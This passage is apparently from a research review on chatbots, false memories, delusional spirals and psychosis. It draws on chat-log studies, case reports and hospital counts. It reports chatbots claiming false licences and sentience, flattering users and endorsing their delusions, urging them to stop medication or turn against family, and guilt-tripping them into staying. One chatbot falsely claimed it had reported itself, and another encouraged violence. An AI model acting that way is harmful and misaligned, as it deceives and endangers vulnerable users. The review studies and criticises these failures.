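Language models acting as therapists often interpret ordinary difficulties as symptoms of mental illness, according to *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026). In *MHSafeEval* (2026), Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues found this among the easiest faults to provoke in eight models, though their simulated clients were deliberately trying to provoke it. Chatbots can also oversimplify the causes of a user's distress. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*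 (2025), mental health professionals tried a chatbot designed to help people rethink negative thoughts, and it once assumed that a user's stress came only from unfinished work.

In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) examined how often models offer an interpretation, meaning the therapist's own hypothesis about a cause or pattern, such as "I wonder if withdrawing protects you from the rejection you expect." Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely offered interpretations when it wrote the next reply in a transcript of real therapy, but it offered them more often than human therapists when it led whole sessions with a simulated patient. Leading whole sessions is closer to how people use chatbots at home. However, most interpretations have nothing to do with abuse, and the psychologists who labelled the transcripts agreed only moderately on what counted as one.

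The idea of a buried trauma may also come from the user. Radcliffe and Patihis cite a survey in which 83% of the German psychotherapists who answered said their patients assumed a link between their symptoms and a trauma they could not recall. A user who assumes this could ask a chatbot what they have repressed.

People already ask similar questions for fun. TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman’s approval* describes a 2024 craze for asking ChatGPT to name something that users might not know about themselves. Daily Dot reports that a similar prompt left one person "gobsmacked" to read that they were torn "between being extraordinary and feeling unseen". That description fits many people, yet it can feel like a personal discovery. If a chatbot told Ruth that she seemed to be protecting herself from something in her past, it could feel just as perceptive while being no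 more informative.

### Authority and imagination

Some chatbots have claimed professional qualifications. A reporter for 404 Media talked to therapy characters on Meta's AI Studio, where users can create their own chatbots. One character said it was a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience, and gave a licence number. Most of the others also listed credentials when the reporter pressed them.

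A general chatbot can seem authoritative without falsely claiming to be licensed. In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, Miles Klee, a journalist who has interviewed people affected by chatbot delusions, says that users see chatbots as objective and all-knowing, and the replies always sound certain. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some Americans use chatbots to make their own diagnoses, and that nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the information helpful.

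It is less clear that authority makes a chatbot's suggestions more dangerous. In the robbery experiment, trust in the AI made no clear difference, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, neither did believing that a human had written the reply. A chatbot's false claim to hold a licence is deceptive in any case, but removing the claim might not make its replies much less persuasive.

No one knows how often chatbots ask users to picture a forgotten event. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because imagining events probably contributed a lot to false memories in both therapy and the laboratory. Baldo and colleagues found that the models they tested seldom started a practical exercise, such as slow breathing, when they led a session themselves, but continued one that a human therapist had begun. By analogy, a chatbot may seldom propose guided imagery but readily go along if Ruth asks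 it to take her back to her uncle's house.

### Repetition and confirmation

Therapy patients usually waited days between sessions, while a chatbot user can return to the same question several times a night. This contact can become extensive, as it did in the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied. Chatbots can also question users persistently. Using transcripts of real therapy, Baldo and colleagues found that models tended to keep probing a topic after the patient had said enough for a human therapist to move on to something practical.

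Repeated questions are not suggestive in themselves. Ruth can answer "nothing" to "What else do you remember?", though hearing it every evening may make her feel there must be more. The Irish mall study found more false memories after each interview, but nobody has tracked people's memories through weeks of conversations with a chatbot.

The evidence on confirmation comes from the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, who instructed their chatbot to endorse false details. Elizabeth Loftus, who worked on that experiment, says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that giving people feedback about their answers is bound to affect them. It is not yet known whether affirmation from ordinary chatbots distorts people's memories of their own lives.

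*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025) argues that therapists must "reality-check" clients who have delusional or intrusive thoughts and little insight into them. An apparent memory of abuse calls for more restraint, because neither a therapist nor a chatbot can know from the conversation whether it is true.

### Displacing relatives

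Relatives can supply facts that a therapist or chatbot lacks, such as where Ruth's uncle was that summer. But some people now consult a chatbot before their family. Kim describes a South Korean survey that asked 1,110 young job seekers where they turned first when something worried them. Friends were the first choice for 31%, generative AI for 26%, family for 18% and a professional counsellor for 4%. Seventy percent said they had confided in AI at some point, and 76% of those had acted on its advice. These results may not apply to other Koreans or to people elsewhere.

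In the most serious cases, the user confides only in the chatbot. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She may have found it easier to tell ChatGPT because it could not react as they would. Her case doesn't show that she would have told someone else without ChatGPT.

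Chatbots have also allegedly turned users against their families. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions a mother's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT convinced a paranoid man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, that his mother was at the centre of a conspiracy. These are extreme cases, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that chatbots can have a milder effect of this kind, since people whose chatbot took their side in a conflict became less willing to make up with the other person.

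### Has a chatbot helped anyone "recover" a memory?

No published study appears to cover people who recovered memories of abuse while talking to a chatbot, or how often chatbots suggest that a user has repressed such memories. The idea that chatbots could repeat this part of therapy's history is therefore an analogy, supported by evidence about the separate steps.

The case of Chad Nicholls, a machine learning researcher from Ohio, has some of the same features. CBS News reports that he asked ChatGPT for parenting advice and the conversation shifted to his own childhood trauma. ChatGPT then began replying in what he called a motherly tone. According to Futurism's *Mirror Mirror*, he had grown up in an abusive religious community and told ChatGPT about it himself, so he was not recovering a memory. He was obsessed with the chatbot for about six months and later felt that it had manipulated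 him. The only explanation he could offer was its long-term memory of what he had told it.

We can infer little from the lack of studies about how common recovered memories are, because researchers would have to ask about them to find out. They could start by repeating Patihis and Pendergrast's survey and adding a question about whether a chatbot had ever raised the possibility of repressed memories. If people had kept their chat logs, researchers could check whether the user or the chatbot raised the idea first.

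### What makes a chatbot safer or more dangerous than a therapist

A therapist who has spent years uncovering repressed memories has a strong reason to defend the theory of repression, because giving it up would mean admitting they had harmed patients. A chatbot has no career or past cases to protect. It may endorse the theory to one user and criticise it to the next, depending on what they ask.

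A company can also correct a chatbot for everyone at once, as OpenAI did by withdrawing the GPT-4o update, whereas therapists' belief in repression outlasted the lawsuits. But a company can spread a mistake just as widely, while even the most prolific recovered-memory therapist could treat only a few hundred patients.

A chatbot's constant availability has both advantages and risks. In Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist*, the psychologist C. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says a chatbot could remind someone close to a panic attack how to calm down at two in the morning, when they can't reach a therapist. But a therapist's session ends after an hour, while a chatbot will continue for as long as the user wants. A user who continues for hours may become short of sleep and more open to suggestion.

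A chatbot's replies also closely follow the user's wording. If Ruth writes that the house felt "heavy", the chatbot may write about the heaviness she has carried since childhood. She could later remember that idea as her own, much as Zindulka and colleagues' participants confused a chatbot's ideas with their own.

A therapist may have a supervisor who questions their methods and a licence they can lose. These protections were not enough in the 1990s, when some supervisors probably also believed in repression, but a general chatbot normally has no clinician following the conversation. Wright adds that therapists, unlike chatbot companies, have a legal duty to keep what patients tell them confidential.

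### What companion chatbots add

A companion chatbot has a lasting persona, with a name, a manner and apparent memories of the user. This can make its suggestions seem to come from someone who knows the user well. The Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, quoted by Craig, points out that people give more weight to information from people they know than to information from other sources, and thinks humanlike chatbots exploit this habit.

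Affection makes it harder to disagree. If Ruth's companion has told her every evening that it loves her and believes her, doubting its account of her childhood may feel like doubting the relationship. The Columbia psychologist Aisha Holder told Craig that users don't have to worry that a chatbot will laugh at them, hold them to a promise or tire of hearing the same complaint. But a friend who tires of hearing Ruth's theory about her uncle may be the first person to question it.

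Role play could supply something like the relative's account in the mall studies. Ruth could ask her companion to play a cousin who stayed at the house that summer, and the cousin could "remember" seeing her cry outside the closed door. She would know that the cousin was fictional, but she might remember the scene after forgetting where it came from. This risk is untested, and most people who role-play presumably don't confuse it with their own past.

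Some companions also discourage users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that several popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. General chatbots can do this too, as GPT-4o did when it urged a simulated user to "stay with me". The Decoder reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to create emotional dependence through humanlike language, constant affirmation and round-the-clock availability. A product can foster dependence even if no one planned it.

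### Evidence of benefit

People who confide in chatbots often report that it helps. But *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Neither opinion is good evidence of the actual effect, since users may feel better after a conversation that harms them later, and many of the doubters may never have tried a chatbot.

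Randomised trials are better evidence. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a generative chatbot they had built for people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, against a waiting list. Baldo and colleagues cite this trial and a 2026 trial by Max Rollwage and colleagues as evidence that such systems can reduce symptoms. Most of Baldo's team work for Sword Health, a digital health company with a commercial interest in the question. A comparison with a waiting list also can't show whether a benefit came from the chatbot's therapy or from having someone or something to talk to.

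Unlike the chatbots most people use, Therabot was designed for treatment, and its makers monitored it during the trial. Scientific American noted in 2025 that it was not on the market, and Craig reported in July 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any therapy app based on a language model. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* points out that general chatbots are far more popular than professionally monitored therapy programs. One reason may be that they are more engaging. Wright says that most people who download a mental health app use it only once.

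Designing a chatbot for therapy changes how it behaves. When Baldo and colleagues had models choose from ten therapeutic techniques before each reply, the average gap between the models and human therapists roughly halved. Putting the same list in the models' instructions had little effect. But a chatbot that resembles a human therapist can still be suggestive, as the human therapists who treated Holly Ramona and Sara were.

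A reduction in symptoms doesn't rule out false memories either. Some patients in the 1990s found comfort in a false story that seemed to explain their distress, and a depression questionnaire would have recorded only that they felt better. Future trials could ask participants, before and after treatment, whether they have begun to remember childhood events they hadn't known about, and whether the chatbot suggested them first.

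## What the conversations of people with chatbot-related delusions show

Trials of therapy chatbots report average changes in symptoms, so they reveal little about the occasional user who becomes delusional. Three published cases give an idea of how that user's conversations go, though some are much better documented than others.

### Three cases

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", whom psychiatrists treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She worked in medicine, understood how language models work, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left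 an AI version of himself for her to find.

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But during another sleepless night, as she gave it more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy", it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother. Her delusions cleared on an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days.

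Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep again on a trip, she came to believe once more that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, so her lack of sleep and the change of medication may have mattered more. Her treatment and the chatbot's words are documented, but her long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking" is self-reported.

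The public evidence about Eugene Torres, an accountant, comes from newspaper reporting. According to the summary in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, he started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which lists published cases, adds that the chatbot told him to stop taking a prescribed medicine and that he reportedly came close to death. His transcripts can show what the chatbot advised, but the claim that he had no history of mental illness is harder to check, since the prescription suggests he was being treated for something. Ketamine can also distort a person's sense of reality on its own.

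The fullest public record of such a conversation comes from Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, who has let journalists and researchers read his exchange with ChatGPT. It ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Fortune, 2025). According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), it began in May 2025, when Brooks asked about pi after watching a video with his son. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil". It later named his supposed theory, claimed it could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on, and urged him to warn security agencies, which he did. It then told him that at least one such agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through the curtains before he went out.

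Ms. A brought her central idea to the chatbot, which mostly reinforced it. Brooks started with a vague thought about geometry, and the chatbot introduced the ideas of broken encryption and surveillance. His case is therefore closer to implanting false beliefs, although he kept asking what else the theory could do.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the company's safety tools on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. The tools classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as agreeing unwaveringly with Brooks and 91% as flattering him as unique. When Brooks finally demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it claimed to have done so, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. The evidence for what Brooks felt, and for how well he was beforehand, is mainly his own account, and he has an interest in how people understand the story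 because he is suing OpenAI.

### The logs of 19 users

Single cases can't show which features are common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The participants came through a public survey, journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved a supposedly conscious AI. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

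The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings. There were too many messages to check by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each message fitted each relevant code, from 0 to 10. They also gave the model the three preceding messages. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. The rest, including those about self-harm and violence, required at least 9.

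To test these labels, the team took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had matched and ten chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Agreement among the three was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.61), and the model's labels matched the majority judgment almost as well (0.57). The model missed few true matches but produced many false ones, and the human majority confirmed only 183 of its 299 matches in this test.

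The table gives the results for several codes and how often people confirmed the model's matches. The percentages are averages across the 19 users, so that the most prolific user, whose log contains 31% of all messages, doesn't dominate.

| What the message did | Share of that party's messages | Matches confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or affirmed the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
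| Chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expressed friendship | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Chatbot expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance look fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, and the one for friendship may be too. Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but their broad definition includes restating what the user has said, which a good listener also does.

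The chatbot claimed to be sentient at least five times in 18 of the 19 logs, and all 19 users wrote as though it were conscious. All of them also wrote at least one message that the model labelled romantic, and 15 wrote five or more. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

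Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Moore and colleagues suspect that such messages keep people talking. The difference could also arise because users who are already in love with a chatbot would probably write more romantic messages and stay longer.

### Replies to talk of suicide and violence

Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. Most of these probably came from a few people, since only three users wrote five or more messages about suicide or self-harm and only two wrote five or more about violence.

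After messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. It responded worse to violent messages, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%, though the paper elsewhere gives the second figure as 17%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

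That reply is alarming even if such replies are rare. The percentages are much less certain, because the researchers hand-checked all the flagged messages from users but not all the replies. In the 20-message tests, people confirmed only three of the model's ten matches for encouraging violence and three of its ten for encouraging self-harm. The true rates of encouragement after a user's violent or suicidal message could therefore be well below those reported.

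### Who is missing from the logs

The study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. Their logs might contain nearly as much praise but almost no claims of sentience, which would suggest that the claims are more dangerous. Or they might contain plenty of both. The team also excluded logs without signs of delusion, which raises figures such as the share of user messages that endorsed a delusion (15.5%).

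The logs also come mostly from one product. Where the team could identify the model, GPT-4o wrote 81% of the messages and GPT-5 another 11.8%. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, and nobody has published a similar study of its current models. GPT-5 also wrote sycophantic and delusional messages in these logs, but the team had too little data to compare the two.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) found a broadly similar pattern in a larger set of 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. Raters with clinical experience found clear signs of delusions in 102 of the accounts. Belief in a conscious AI was again the most common theme, at 46% of those cases, and 57% involved grandiose beliefs. About half of the accounts with delusions described the chatbot as validating the user's beliefs.

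This confirmation is only partly independent, because the Human Line Project also collected these accounts. Brooks now works for the group and helped connect Moore and colleagues with participants. People who join may have learned from one another how to describe what happened to them, although this couldn't have changed their existing logs.

Relatives and friends also reported loss of insight (the person not recognising the beliefs as false) more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may be unable to recognise or report it, but that relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases. A study that relies on users to come forward would miss people who still believe what the chatbot told them.

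### Who influences whom

Counting messages doesn't reveal whether the user or the chatbot was leading. Mehta and colleagues investigated this with nearly the same set of messages, using only whether each one endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every delusional message adds to a store of influence, which then fades. For the chatbot's influence on the user, the equation is:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

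Here uₜ is the number of delusional messages the chatbot has sent since the user last wrote, zₜ is the chatbot's stored influence when the user writes message t, and λ is how fast that influence fades. The stored influence multiplies the odds that message t is delusional by e^(βzₜ), where β is the strength of the effect. Similar equations describe the user's influence on the chatbot and the influence each has on their own later messages. The team estimated λ and β for each of these four influences from the logs.

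Each number in the table is the factor by which a single delusional message multiplies the odds that a later message is delusional, based on the average estimates.

| Influence | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| User on own later messages | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |

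A user's delusional message more than triples the odds that the chatbot's next reply will be delusional, but has almost no effect by the third reply. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first and fades more slowly, though half of it is gone within a single user message.

The chatbot's earlier messages had the strongest influence on its own later ones. Each delusional reply made further delusional replies more likely, and this effect lasted long enough to build up over successive replies. On average, the combined effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional, while the chatbot's influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional user message by a little under half. A chatbot that stopped echoing the user's latest message might therefore still repeat its own claims from an hour earlier.

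Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model and refitted it. The reduced model predicted users' messages significantly worse. This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo delusions that would have developed in the same way without them.

A link between the chatbot's messages and the user's later ones doesn't prove causation, because something outside the conversation, such as the start of a manic episode, could be driving the user's messages. Language models are also good at continuing a line of thought, so the chatbot may state a conclusion that the user was about to reach anyway. And if the labelling misses a delusional message from the user, the chatbot's reply may be the only remaining sign of what the user was thinking, so the analysis would overstate the chatbot's influence on the user's next message.

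The model also resets influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can't capture what a user broods on overnight or what the chatbot's memory feature carries over. It covers only messages that endorse delusions, so it can't show whether a chatbot that disagreed would have helped.

### How the episodes began and ended

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. They often started with practical tasks, such as work or creative projects, then moved on to emotional support, role play or intensive collaboration. Some came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority", and several believed it was alive. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to patent their ideas, and some lost sleep or money. Many people in the chat-log study also gave interviews to the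 research team, so the interviews are better for explaining the logs than for confirming them.

Micky Small, a screenwriter in Los Angeles, had used ChatGPT almost daily for a year and a half. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, her spiral began when she asked how long they had been working together, and the chatbot answered that they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Small already believed in past lives, and ChatGPT told her about thousands of her own. It also promised that she would meet her soulmate, Aven, on a beach.

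Nobody came to the beach, but Small went on believing. About a month later she waited for Aven at a bookstore, again on ChatGPT's recommendation, and again nobody came. She says her spiral ended then. Chad Nicholls, who had been trying to build a therapeutic chatbot with ChatGPT's help, stopped after seeing a television report about Brooks. Joe Alary, another Ontario man whom Milton describes, thought he was close to a grand theory of physics. He still believed this after a stay in a psychiatric ward, and stopped only when programmers he had hired found that his files contained nothing but meaningless code.

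Other people did not always correct these false beliefs. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm encouraged him. His brother told him to snap out of it, but by then Brooks trusted the chatbot more, and it argued at length that his brother was wrong.

Brooks gave up his belief with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. When he first described his theory to it, Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern-day Einstein. Later he realised that his questions had been leading, so he opened a new chat and asked, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. For half an hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT said that none of it was true.

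In these accounts, people usually stopped believing when they encountered something the chatbot couldn't explain away, such as an empty bookstore or a useless file. But people who never stopped believing are unlikely to give interviews about recovery. Only eight of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned recovery, while 30 described continuing symptoms. The form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery, so the outcome of most of these episodes is unknown.

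## How common chatbot-related psychosis is and whether chatbots cause it

The people in the chat logs and the support group came forward because something had gone wrong, so their accounts can't show how often chatbot use and psychosis occur together. Hospitals in Tennessee and Denmark searched their records for cases and found a few dozen patients over several years, while OpenAI estimates that more than half a million of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

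### What the counts measure

The largest clinical search took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues classified 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). That is about one patient in 7,700.

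An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The team searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, which left 73. Three raters read the notes and found, besides the 28 cases, 17 patients whose interactions with AI seemed neutral and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

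Researchers in Aarhus searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, found in 11 patients, but the 38 also include people with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Only the 11 are roughly comparable to Vanderbilt's 28, and they amount to about one patient in 4,900.

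In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to CBS News. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody outside the company has validated the figure. The figure also doesn't separate delusions connected with chatbots from any other psychosis.

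The Human Line Project had heard from more than 400 people by 2026, but nobody knows how many others had a similar experience and never found the group.

| Source | Who could be counted | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 215,712 mental health patients over 40 months | Psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use | 28 (0.013%) |
| Central Denmark | 53,974 psychiatric patients over 33 months | Notes suggesting any harm from a chatbot | 38 (0.07%), of whom 11 had delusions (0.02%) |
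| OpenAI | 800 million users in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | About 560,000 (0.07%) |
| Human Line Project | Anyone who found the group's form | Reports with clear signs of delusions | 102 of 185 reports |

### Why the counts don't fit on one scale

The Danish rate of harm and OpenAI's estimate are both 0.07%, but only by coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over almost three years, suggested some kind of harm from a chatbot. OpenAI's figure is the share of all users who showed worrying signs in a single week, whatever the cause.

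Hospital records almost certainly miss many cases. Only 126 of the Danish patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot, and staff did not routinely ask. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25–50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, though there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients. Even if only a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, more than 40 times the number in the notes. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, patients who do mention a chatbot may also withhold what they told it.

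Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks there are many more cases than it found, and he is probably right. But the study's 30% (38 of 126) is not a reliable estimate of the share of patients harmed by the chatbots they use, because clinicians have more reason to record chatbot use that confirmed a delusion than use that helped with a job application.

OpenAI's estimate is based on flagged conversations, not diagnoses. It could be too high, because any method that screens hundreds of millions of people for something rare will flag many by mistake. If the method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, which would be most of the 560,000 people in the estimate. The method could also miss people, since someone with a firm delusion may write about it calmly.

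People also develop psychosis without chatbots. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Hannah Jongsma estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have about 216,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If those people use ChatGPT as much as everyone else, they account for more than 2.5 million of its weekly users. OpenAI's 560,000 could therefore all be people who would have been ill anyway.

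Coincidences are even more likely among young adults. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. First episodes of psychosis are also most common at these ages, so many will follow chatbot use by chance alone.

Clinicians' impressions also vary. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news but didn't see one, according to Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience is consistent with the Vanderbilt figures, since at one case in 7,700 patients, a psychiatrist who had seen 1,000 patients would have about a 12% chance of having seen a case. Vanderbilt may also have had more cases than most hospitals, because its team started looking for cases after noticing some.

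### Trigger, amplifier, theme or symptom

If a man becomes psychotic after months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, the chatbot may have triggered an illness that he would otherwise have had later or not at all. It may have worsened symptoms that had already begun. It may have supplied only the theme of his delusions, so that before chatbots existed he would have had the same illness but believed that his television was watching him. Or he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already falling ill and couldn't sleep. More than one of these can be true, since someone may seek out a chatbot because of early symptoms that it then makes worse.

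The Vanderbilt raters sorted their 28 cases along similar lines, judging that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% (18 patients) and was the object of the delusion in 21% (six). That leaves four patients for the other two categories, "catalyst" (the chatbot set off new symptoms) and "co-author". Nobody has clinically validated this rating system, and the raters had only clinicians' notes to work from.

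Milder symptoms often come before a first episode of psychosis, so a chatbot can worsen a person's first episode without having started it. The chatbot could therefore usually have amplified something that was already there, even though 61% of the 28 patients were in their first episode. Julia Sheffield, of the Vanderbilt team, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what they are beginning to experience. Only 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use were in a first episode. This difference may mean that chatbots do most harm while beliefs are still forming, but age could also explain it, since younger patients are probably more likely both to use a chatbot and to be having a first episode.

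The patients with no recorded chatbot use are the best evidence that AI can be merely the theme of a delusion rather than a cause. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, note that delusions often reflect what people in a society are thinking about. A delusion that features a chatbot is therefore no evidence that talking to one contributed to it.

### Which came first

If chatbots trigger psychosis, heavy use should come before the first symptoms. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the clearest example. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American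 tariffs, and ChatGPT's replies consistently supported the idea. His doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

This case is good evidence that someone with no known vulnerability can become psychotic during intense chatbot use. It can't show that he would have stayed well without the chatbot, because first manic episodes often come in early adulthood, and mania itself makes people write more and sleep less.

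Other case reports involve more competing causes. Caldwell and Ho's patient also had drug-induced psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. Ms. A, the patient in San Francisco, relapsed after losing sleep and changing medication, with little encouragement from the chatbot.

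In the Human Line reports, Morrin and colleagues suspected a first appearance of mental illness in 45% of cases and a worsening of existing illness in only 11%, roughly the reverse of the Vanderbilt pattern. The way the group received its reports probably explains much of the difference. People who blame a chatbot for an illness have more reason to contact such a group than people who were already ill, and relatives may not have noticed early symptoms. About 55% of users who reported for themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of reports from relatives and friends, whose form did not ask about one. The raters also agreed poorly on which reports described a new illness (kappa = 0.35).

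### Whether heavier use means more risk

The case that chatbots cause psychosis would be stronger if heavier users were more likely to become ill. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. A questionnaire about early symptoms put 28% at elevated risk of psychosis. A high score means only that a proper assessment is more likely to find a problem. Among people who had used generative AI, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The higher-risk group also had about three times the odds of seeing the chatbot as a therapist.

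The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether heavy use produced the symptoms or the symptoms led to heavy use. Some results suggest that people with symptoms were looking for comfort. The questionnaire score correlated at .33 with using AI for emotional support, but only .15 with using it to get tasks done. The two groups did not differ clearly in how long their sessions lasted. This is slight evidence against the idea that long conversations cause the harm, although few people in either group reported sessions of more than half an hour.

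Among the 64 Human Line reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Torous told CBS News that many of the bad outcomes linked to ChatGPT came after prolonged use and thousands of messages. A chatbot's influence may build up slowly, but if use was harmless for a long time, the trouble could also have begun when something else changed, such as the model, its memory or the user's health.

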